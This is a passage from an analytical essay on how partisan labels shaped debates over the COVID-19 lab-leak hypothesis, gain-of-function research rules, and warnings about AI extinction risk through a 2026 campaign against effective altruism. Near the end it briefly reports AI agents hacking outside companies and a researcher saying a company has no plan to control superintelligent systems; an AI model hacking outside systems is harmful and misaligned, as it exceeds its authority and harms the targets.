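Meanwhile, the laboratory-origin hypothesis was becoming associated with Republicans. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, raised it early and repeatedly. In one interview he called natural causes "still the most likely hypothesis" and said only that people had to ask about the laboratory. Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media, included that quotation in *Medical journal Lancet disavows coronavirus conspiracy theories*, whose full headline also contains the phrase "right-wing disinformation". The article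 shows how a careful version of a claim can be given the same label as a wild one. In April 2020, Trump said he had seen evidence that gave him high confidence in a laboratory origin, but wouldn't describe it. He also spoke of the "Chinese virus" and "kung flu" at a time when Asian Americans were reporting harassment. A scientist could therefore avoid the hypothesis for respectable reasons unrelated to whether it was true.

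Some scientists were more confident in public than they had been in private. In March 2020, the virologist Kristian Andersen and four colleagues wrote that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". Messages from early February, which a House committee later released, show that Andersen had thought a lab escape was likely. He says that further evidence changed his mind. But Undark notes that senior NIH officials also took part in discussions that acknowledged a possible leak, and that the public learned of these discussions more than a year later, through a lawsuit. By then, the secrecy looked to many people like a cover-up, which gave Republicans a second grievance and made the older dispute about gain-of-function research partisan.

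### The same argument with different signatures

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, published an article in November 2020 saying there were two viable explanations for the pandemic's origin and very little data. It attracted modest attention. In May 2021, Bloom, Chan and Baric (2021) joined Relman and 14 others in a letter to *Science* that made much the same point: "Theories of accidental release from a lab and zoonotic spillover both remain viable." (*Zoonotic spillover* is the passage of a disease from animals to people.) The journal told Relman that people had mentioned the letter on social media more than any other it had published.

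In Stanford Magazine's *Germ Theories* (2021), Relman attributes the difference to the co-authors, the journal and the timing. The organisers had looked for experts who had mostly kept their opinions on the origin to themselves. They included Ralph Baric, a leading coronavirus researcher whose work with the Wuhan institute's best-known scientist made him a very unlikely signatory. The timing helped because Trump had left office and a World Health Organization (WHO) team had just called a leak extremely unlikely, though it had not investigated any Chinese laboratory and had no mandate to do so.

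Scientists could sign the letter without believing in a leak. Zimmer and Gorman (2021) reported that one signer, Sarah Cobey, thought an animal origin more likely. Another, Michael Worobey, later led a 2022 study that traced the early cases to a Wuhan market that sold live animals. Andersen objected that the letter implied "a false equivalence" between an explanation with evidence and one without. His criticism of the wording is fair, though he too supported further inquiry.

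### Is it true, and was it worth asking?

By the middle of 2025, official bodies had reached these conclusions about the origin of the virus:

| Body | More likely origin | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Four US intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council (2021) | Natural | Low |
| FBI (2021) | Laboratory | Moderate |
| US Department of Energy (2023) | Laboratory | Low |
| CIA (2025) | Laboratory | Low |
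| WHO advisory group (2025) | Natural | None given; could not rule out a laboratory |

Counting these assessments as votes would be a mistake, because low confidence means that an agency has scant or ambiguous information, and the agencies share much of what they have. The WHO group said the available evidence pointed towards animals, but China had not supplied genetic sequences from many early patients, details of the animals in the markets, or records of the Wuhan laboratories' work and safety. The CIA's analysts finished their assessment before John Ratcliffe, a Trump appointee who had long believed in a leak, became director, although its release two days after he took over looks suspicious. In April 2025 the White House turned a government COVID-19 website into a page that presented the leak as established fact, which went well beyond what any of the agencies had said.

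The case for investigating the hypothesis is much easier to judge. Suppose that in early 2020 a scientist thought there was a 10% chance of a laboratory accident. This was not absurd, since the original SARS virus had infected workers at a Beijing laboratory in 2004. Trump might have blamed the laboratory whether or not it was responsible, so his accusation was no reason to raise or lower the estimate. Dismissing the idea because he held it was the genetic fallacy. A 10% chance is more than enough to justify an inquiry into a disease that killed millions, because the answer affects which precautions are worth taking against the next pandemic.

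The label certainly delayed discussion of a leak, whether or not it delayed that inquiry. Two well-known scientists told Relman that they agreed with his draft but feared that readers would think it endorsed the leak theory and that it would feed anti-Asian racism. Relman said Democratic policymakers "had largely shunned" the possibility of a leak until the letter appeared, and that at a House hearing two months later they were as interested as the Republicans. From February to May 2021, Facebook removed posts that said people had made the virus. Relman also doubted that he would have spoken out at 40, with his career still ahead of him.

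It is much harder to show that the label kept the world from learning how the pandemic began. American intelligence agencies were already looking into a possible accident in the spring of 2020. The records that might settle the question are in China, whose government had reasons to withhold them regardless of how Western scientists asked. An early, united request from scientists might have obtained a little more evidence while memories and samples were fresh, but Trump's accusations had probably also made Chinese cooperation less likely. A reasonable guess is that the label delayed open scientific debate by about a year but kept rather little evidence from being found. People on both sides of the debate also faced abuse. One of Relman's callers told him that a scientist who had dismissed the possibility of a leak was receiving death threats.

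### Masks, distancing and vaccines

Measures against the virus acquired party labels even faster than the question of its origin did. In March 2020, 89% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans approved of cancelling large gatherings. By autumn, only about half of Republicans still supported travel restrictions, while support among Democrats stayed higher.

Leaders on both sides helped make health advice partisan. When the CDC began recommending masks in April 2020, Trump announced at the same briefing that he didn't intend to wear one. In June, after many experts had condemned protests against lockdowns, more than a thousand health professionals signed a letter supporting mass protests against racism, arguing that racism was also a danger to health. Conservatives who concluded that the experts' advice depended on the protesters' cause had some reason to trust them less. In October, the Democratic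 candidate for vice president, Kamala Harris, said she would take a vaccine if doctors recommended it, but not if Trump told her to.

That same month, Ryan Baxter-King and colleagues began testing such endorsements. *Endorsements vs. information* reports ten experiments with 85,191 responses from American adults, carried out between 2020 and 2022. In each, the researchers randomly varied a message and compared the answers with those of a control group. Some of the results, in percentage points, were:

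| Message | Who answered | Average change in support or intention |
|---|---|---|
| Trump endorses a vaccine (October 2020) | All adults | −9.2 |
| Anthony Fauci endorses it (October 2020) | All adults | +5.5 |
| Joe Biden endorses it (spring 2021) | Unvaccinated adults | −9.7 |
| CDC recommends masks for the unvaccinated only (June 2021) | All adults | +6.0 |
| Details of how contagious the Delta variant is (September 2021) | Unvaccinated adults | None detected |
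| Winter surge and booster facts (October 2022) | Vaccinated adults without a booster | +8.3 |
| The same facts, about a booster for one's children (October 2022) | Parents of vaccinated children | +16.2 |

Trump's endorsement made Democrats less willing to be vaccinated and strong Republicans more willing. Democrats may have been reacting to safety concerns as well as to party. The question described a vaccine that would come through "a fast-track approval process" within weeks, and Trump was weeks away from an election, so a careful person could have taken his enthusiasm as a sign that officials had rushed it. Adding an endorsement from Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease expert, cancelled the negative effect of Trump's, as one would expect if people were partly worried about safety.

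Biden's and Barack Obama's endorsements in 2021 did about as much damage as Trump's had, with no clear difference between the parties. The most willing people had already been vaccinated by then, so the researchers were asking a more reluctant group. Perhaps its members distrusted a vaccine that a president had to promote. Some later trials with Republican messengers had better results.

Telling people what the CDC recommended changed Democrats' and Republicans' views by similar amounts, even though Republican politicians had been attacking the agency for a year. In September 2021, support for masks for everyone fell by about 5 points with each step along a seven-category scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican, or roughly 32 points from end to end. Learning that the CDC recommended them raised support by only 1.5 points. A message can therefore persuade both parties equally without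 narrowing the gap between them.

The evidence that nonpartisan messages are safer than endorsements is good in Trump's case, but the comparison is otherwise weaker than it appears. Nonpartisan information worked on people who had already accepted a COVID-19 vaccine, but had no detectable effect on unvaccinated adults or on parents' intentions for unvaccinated children. Nobody tested Biden's endorsement on people who had already accepted a vaccine, who were easier to persuade. The experiments also measured stated intentions, and the researchers had no time to preregister their analyses.

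### The 2025 order

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a new policy on risky pathogen research. Lipsitch gave it an "A minus" in Zimmer and Mueller (2024). Universities prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

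The White House's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) opens with the danger to American lives and then immediately blames the Biden administration for lax oversight. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called "countries of concern like China and Iran", and suspended such research at home until a new policy was ready. Some journalists responded to the order's political associations. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* introduced it as part of Trump's promotion of the lab leak theory. But the case for limits never depended on what happened in Wuhan, since Lipsitch and Galvani had made it six years before the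 pandemic.

Implementation went badly at first. In July 2025, NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of which dealt with tuberculosis, a slow-spreading disease that antibiotics can treat. Almost none involved the viruses that worried the critics. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who had fought for restrictions for years, told Britschgi that the officials in charge of virology had "simply nullified" the order by not reporting their riskiest projects. He was inferring this, and a vague definition applied in a hurry could have produced a similar list. In August, two advisers who favoured strict rules lost their posts, and the September deadline passed without a policy.

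The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for work that would make a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it to spread, if the result could seriously harm society. Researchers must declare whether their proposals might fall under the ban, and a single independent body outside the funding agencies reviews the doubtful cases. That body can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers declared to carry no risk. Scientists who fail to report dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded research, and extending it to that research would require new legislation. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspensions remain in force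 until that guidance and the review system are in place.

### Did the biosecurity specialists gain?

Critics of the research gained a good deal on paper. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Critics had long objected that NIH both funded the experiments and decided which ones needed extra scrutiny. In Stanford CISAC's *Stanford Researchers Recommend Stronger Oversight of Risky Research on Pathogens*, Relman and other specialists had asked in 2022, under Biden, for a reset of the rules. A Democratic administration probably would not have gone as far as a ban.

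They lost time and influence over the details in the process. A policy that Lipsitch thought nearly good enough had been one day from taking effect. Its successor covers all pathogens instead of a limited group, and he told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that its implementation could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". ASM (2026), the microbiologists' professional society, said the broad categories would impede work on infectious disease. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon that the policy was meant to discourage all research on the subject. She objects partly to the administration's motives, so clearer wording alone would not answer her objection.

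A partisan origin can also make a rule easier to undo, since a later president can withdraw a policy that Congress never passed. Legislation had looked possible in September 2024, when 14 of the 15 members of a Senate committee supported a bill by the Republican Rand Paul to create an independent review board. The committee's Democratic chairman called the bill "a good compromise", but the full Senate didn't vote on it before the session ended. Partisanship was not the only obstacle, since some specialists who wanted more oversight opposed the bill on its merits.

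Lipsitch is a useful guide for a listener who can't judge the science. He welcomed Obama's pause and gave Biden's policy a good but imperfect grade. He cautiously supported Trump's 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, but later criticised the policy that followed as vague. Because his verdicts on the rules did not depend on which president issued them, his warnings about the research are harder to dismiss as partisan.

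## Case history: AI warnings up to 2025

The critics of risky virus research were mostly well-known academics, and an early attempt to label them reactionaries failed. By contrast, for about a decade, many of the people who warned about advanced AI belonged to a small movement with a few very rich donors. Opponents already had a name for the whole group by the time famous computer scientists joined them in large numbers.

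### From side interest to public face

Fears about AI are older than the effective altruism (EA) movement. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that as machines became more capable, the catastrophe "of the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". EA took up the subject about half a century later. Its founders launched the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012 and recruited mostly by talking about global poverty. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, made AI safety a priority, and the EA careers charity 80,000 Hours called AI the world's most pressing problem.

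In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that the effective altruism movement had always cared most about AI and hid this to attract members. She cites old forum posts as evidence. In 2012 William MacAskill wrote that if one took the arguments about human extinction seriously, preventing it was far more important than relieving poverty. In 2015 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist community who had been warning about AI for years, wrote that extinction risk "cannot be the public face of EA". Scott Alexander agreed that members "should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

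These posts show that some influential members wanted newcomers to hear about malaria nets first, which is a fair reason to trust those members a little less. The posts are weaker evidence for Weiss-Blatt's claim that the founders planned from the start to mislead donors, because the members were writing on open forums and a 2019 guide advised them to mention several causes so that newcomers wouldn't feel tricked. The posts also show that members in 2015 feared talk of AI would make effective altruism seem weird, though by 2023 the movement was making such talk seem weird instead.

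The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that rich tech donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading leading institutions that the danger was serious, and that this produced a supply of people who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how AI safety researchers built their own intellectual world outside academia, which freed them from its drawbacks but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths. This probably hurt their credibility, since outsiders who wanted a second opinion often got one from the same circle.

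### Twelve months that fixed the label

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. He had been one of the largest donors to effective altruism (EA), and his charitable fund had paid for AI safety projects. A year later a jury convicted him of seven fraud charges, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Most of the public heard of EA through him. His crimes are a reason to doubt how well EA's leaders judged people, but they are not evidence about AI.

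The warnings became front-page news a few months after the collapse. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It drew more than 30,000 signatures. In May, AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories included people who did not need EA's money or approval, such as Geoffrey Hinton. But the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022.

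Critics soon treated the warning as a product of the group behind it. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes a *Washington Post* article about Stanford students. The article called extinction a "purely hypothetical risk" from "the fringes of tech culture" and cited people who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research.

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* gave the critics names and sums. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had picked three senators to help him lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Jason Matheny's career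 closely linked several of the institutions involved. He had founded a Georgetown think tank funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy ($97 million by 2021) and had worked in Joe Biden's White House. He then ran the RAND Corporation, which received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2023, and that September he joined a trust that helps govern Anthropic.

Horizon replied that it pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. Open Philanthropy had described the programme somewhat differently in August 2022, writing that it would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it expected no particular worldview. Paying for congressional fellows is legal, and other groups do it. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, made the most reasonable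 demand, full disclosure of where the fellows came from. If senators know who pays an adviser, they can judge how much to discount the advice.

Other outlets retold the story for their own readers, presenting the same grants as evidence of either corporate power or progressive influence. Naked Capitalism ran it in 2023 under a headline that began *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* and gave the purpose as "Silicon Valley Favoring AI Policies". The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation called the funder "left-wing".

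A month after Politico's article, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who removed him had EA ties. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of an EA charity. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Many people in Silicon Valley concluded that effective altruists had almost destroyed a valuable company out of fear of AI. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. When few people were still following the story, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI found that the board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted over the safety of the company's products.

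### "TESCREAL" and the charge of distraction

Some of the fiercest critics of the extinction warnings wanted more regulation of AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the attention to extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would focus on AI only once, so a law about the wrong problem would use up the only chance.

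Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres went further with TESCREAL, their collective name for effective altruism and six related ideologies. They recall in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that they coined it while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the website. Their paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, traces the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most things a human mind can) back to Anglo-American eugenics. The label covers both people who want to build such a system as soon as possible and people who want to ban it. It is partly right as intellectual history, since both groups came out of some of the same online forums, but close to useless as a guide to what anyone believes about AI. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all.

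Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch criticise the reasoning itself. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they object to the way longtermists multiply small probabilities by enormous futures. Suppose a trillion people could live in the future. A measure that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth

10¹² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁶

or a million lives, more than almost any rule about today's AI could save. Müller and Spielkamp reply that the probability is only somebody's opinion, and that rights and dignity never enter the sum. They also suspect that companies like this kind of risk because it threatens no current profits. If AI stays under control, the companies keep earning, and if it doesn't, profits will no longer matter.

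This is a good objection to longtermism, but a person can fear AI without being a longtermist. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone in the next few decades would mean 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today. The dispute is over whether 1% is a reasonable estimate.

It is easier to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three experiments from February to June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content.

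The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first study they increased it by 0.18 points. The only result that favoured the critics came from the second study, where people who read about extinction expected present harms to matter less, by 0.42 points out of 10. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in the third study thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

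The experiments are strong evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both present harms and extinction. They can't refute Venkatasubramanian's argument, because a committee's time is limited in a way that worry is not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention are still an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds the argument largely unsupported, partly because attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside the talk of extinction. That attention might have grown faster without the talk of extinction, though nobody has shown this.

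### "Doomer", "decel" and "woke AI"

Investors and engineers who wanted faster progress had their own names for the people giving warnings. Mathur describes effective accelerationism, or e/acc, as a direct rejection of "doomer" effective altruists, and names Marc Andreessen and the physicist Guillaume Verdon as its leaders. The other common insult became "decel", short for decelerationist. Unlike "doomer", which mocks a forecast, "decel" refers to a remedy, so it invites solution aversion. Listeners will imagine someone stopping useful technology, even if that person only wants a company to test its models.

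AI companies also used "safety" for the filters that keep chatbots from producing slurs or taking political sides, and many conservatives met the word in that sense. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. Google suspended the feature, and the episode became the best-known example of "woke AI". Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already combined the two meanings of safety. It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government, and it also dealt with discrimination and civil rights. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order for imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas", and Donald Trump did so on his first day back in office.

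US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" when he removed the word "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute. Complaints about biased chatbots had some basis, but the institute mainly studied risks such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Because chatbot bias and these security risks were both called "safety", a politician could dismiss them together.

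### SB 1047: labels on a bill

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 to guard against AI catastrophes, such as a weapon that causes mass deaths or a cyberattack that causes more than $500 million in damage. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the final version covered models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to adapt from an existing covered model. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such disasters, write and follow a safety plan, publish an edited copy of it, pay for an outside audit every year, and be able to shut down any copy of a model under their control. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, it also required them to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

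Opinion on the bill did not split along party lines. Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio endorsed it, and so did Elon Musk, who was campaigning for Trump. Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress.

Opponents of California's SB 1047 said "doomers" and effective altruists had written the bill, and cited as proof that the Center for AI Safety's political arm was one of its sponsors. They also pointed out that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems and might profit from compulsory audits. Hendrycks then gave up his stake, which was a better response than arguing about his motives. The label fitted only part of the coalition, since the other sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on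 economic policy.

The bill's supporters had a similar complaint. Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, wrote that the bill would destroy open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify), and Pelosi cited her as an authority. Lovely's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* points out that neither Li's article nor Pelosi's statement mentioned Li's billion-dollar start-up, which Andreessen Horowitz had backed. Readers should have been told about the start-up, but they would still have needed to check Li's claim against the bill.

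Brookings identified four claims of this kind and compared them with the text:

| What opponents said | What the bill said at the time | What legislators later changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must prove that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe | They must give "reasonable assurance", which "does not mean full certainty" | The standard became "reasonable care", which courts know well |
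| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Perjury required a statement the developer knew to be false | Civil liability replaced perjury |
| The shutdown rule would kill open-source AI | The rule covered copies under the developer's control, but one clause was ambiguous | The ambiguous clause now mentioned control too |
| Start-ups and academics would have to comply | Only models trained with enormous computing power counted | A minimum training cost was added, mainly because computing gets cheaper |

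Li's claim about open source was the most defensible of the four. Releasing a model with dangerous abilities would still have been risky for its developer, since anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

Some objections were neither misstatements nor insults. In its August 2024 letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz called his intention laudable but argued that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead. People could also reasonably think that a law should regulate how companies use AI instead of how they build it. The biggest concession went to Anthropic, a company often accused of being run by effective altruists. At its request, legislators removed the attorney general's power to sue over careless practices before any harm was imminent.

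The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used for something risky and covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He did not mention effective altruists or doomers. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe.

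The reasons Newsom gave were about the intervention, as a governor's should be, but they don't show what persuaded him. His point about small models supports a broader bill at least as much as it supports no bill. Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that Andreessen Horowitz had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. The labels and false claims probably had more effect earlier, when they helped to recruit opponents and gave legislators reasons to soften the text. Newsom also wrote that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, so in California, at least, the long fight over catastrophic risk had not stopped the legislature from passing other AI bills.

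### David Sacks and the billion dollars

The next attack came from David Sacks, Trump's White House adviser on AI. He had entered the "doomer" debate in August 2025 with a post arguing that humans remained in control of AI. In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in an essay that AI is "more akin to something grown than something made" and that its makers do not fully understand it. Sacks accused him of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti (2025) reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. In regulatory capture, companies gain influence over the rules meant to restrain them and use those rules against smaller rivals.

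Anthropic's record fits poorly with Sacks's claim, which implies that the company would seek rules that start-ups would find hard to meet. Clark had opposed licences for AI companies in 2023 because they looked "like picking winners", and in 2024 Anthropic asked for a weaker SB 1047. In 2025 it supported SB 53, a lighter Californian law whose main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes most start-ups. Amodei made this point in his reply, where he also quoted Vance with approval. Anthropic may still profit from a reputation for caution, and a rule it already follows costs it less than it costs a careless competitor.

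Albergotti thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, agreed, but he called Anthropic hypocritical because its example makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI. If he is right, Anthropic's conduct is open to criticism, but its warning is no less likely to be true.

In November, Sacks widened the charge to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports Sacks's claim that American distrust of AI was manufactured with "propaganda money" from effective altruist billionaires. Sacks relied on Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with extinction from AI and traced much of their funding to a few donors. The donors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (who finances Open Philanthropy), Jaan Tallinn of Skype, cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, and Bankman-Fried.

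A handful of donors did pay for much of the field, and Open Philanthropy was by far the largest. In a post reproduced in *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explains that two earlier totals, $500 million and $883 million, left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, and that the real totals were nearer $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The institute therefore accounts for roughly half of the headline number, and most of its money came from a single gift of cryptocurrency by Buterin. The totals count that gift whether or not the institute has spent it, so they don't measure spending, let alone spending on propaganda. Some of the other money paid for technical research, including work at AI companies.

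Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, notes that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023. It has an interest in making AI safety look underfunded, but the gap between climate and AI safety funding is too large for that to matter much. The AI industry had money too, and set up $100 million political funds in 2025, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed one of them.

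Concentrated funding is a good reason to count the funded groups as fewer than hundreds of independent voices, but it does not show that one person directs them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that the field was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggested, and that rich people agreeing that a risk is serious is no reason to dismiss it. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its concerns. The claim about leaders is more useful because a listener can check it without trusting Open Philanthropy.

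Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had changed public opinion. In it, 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the two countries differ in many ways besides how much effective altruists spent there, and the same polling put Canada at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%, though the donors had concentrated on Washington and Silicon Valley. Adelstein also observed that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the risks the billionaires talk about. Hoes and Gilardi had found much the same in their experiments, even among people who had just read five headlines about the end of humanity.

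## Case history: the 2026 campaign against effective altruism

In 2025, investors, writers and one White House adviser led the attack on "doomers". In September 2026, President Trump and the Defense Department joined the attack, and the department contrasted effective altruism (EA) with "Americanism".

Two disputes earlier in the year led up to the campaign. In February, the Pentagon tried to renegotiate Anthropic's terms of use as part of a defence deal worth roughly $200 million. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, insisted that the Claude models be available for "all lawful purposes". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military, most likely a reference to this dispute. The department therefore had a grievance against Anthropic as a supplier months before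 it posted anything about Americanism.

The other quarrel was among conservatives. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter from the group Humans First asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, effective altruists had a role in the group's origins, and some Trump allies wondered whether it was "astroturf", a grassroots front for rich donors. It is fair to ask whom the group represents, but Bannon could fear AI regardless of who funds the group, and its origins don't make the letter's proposal any better or worse.

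### From a resignation to a "hoax"

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused the company and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people or accounts saw the post within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that more senior people had said much the same before. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

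Some of Coxon's former colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and wrote that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Hubinger is a reluctant source because he was talking about his own employer, so his statement deserves more weight than the view count. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development.

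Heads of AI companies then called for a slower pace. Dario Amodei of Anthropic did so in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also supported slowing down. They were responding partly to incidents in which AI agents had hacked outside companies.

Trump's allies were already calling the alarm a plot. In the week of the resignation, David Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming elections and the threat from open-source AI. On 11 September, Thorne (2026) described it as an orchestrated launch in *The Birth of a Panic*, published on the conservative site PJ Media.

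The president joined in on Monday, 14 September. In a series of posts he blamed Democrats for stoking the panic and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), he listed fear of AI with the Russia investigation, his impeachments and climate change as "hoaxes". Anyone who already believed that enemies had invented the other items could dismiss fear of AI in the same way, without considering Hubinger's 10%. That day he also phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia during an on-stage interview at a conference and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

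The Defense Department's post, "Americanism, not effective altruism", appeared by the next day, and the White House reposted it. Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". On 16 September, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported Sacks's suggestion that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. A day later, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described official memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Memes suit this purpose because they can convey an identity but have little room for an argument. The Defense Department's post, for example, presents Americanism and effective altruism as incompatible without explaining why.

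### The memo

In the following week, a memo circulated in the White House, and Curi and Caputo (2026) published parts of it on 24 September in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. A political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House wrote it. Some later reports, including the one eNCA carried, call it "a White House memo", which makes an outsider's draft sound like a government position.

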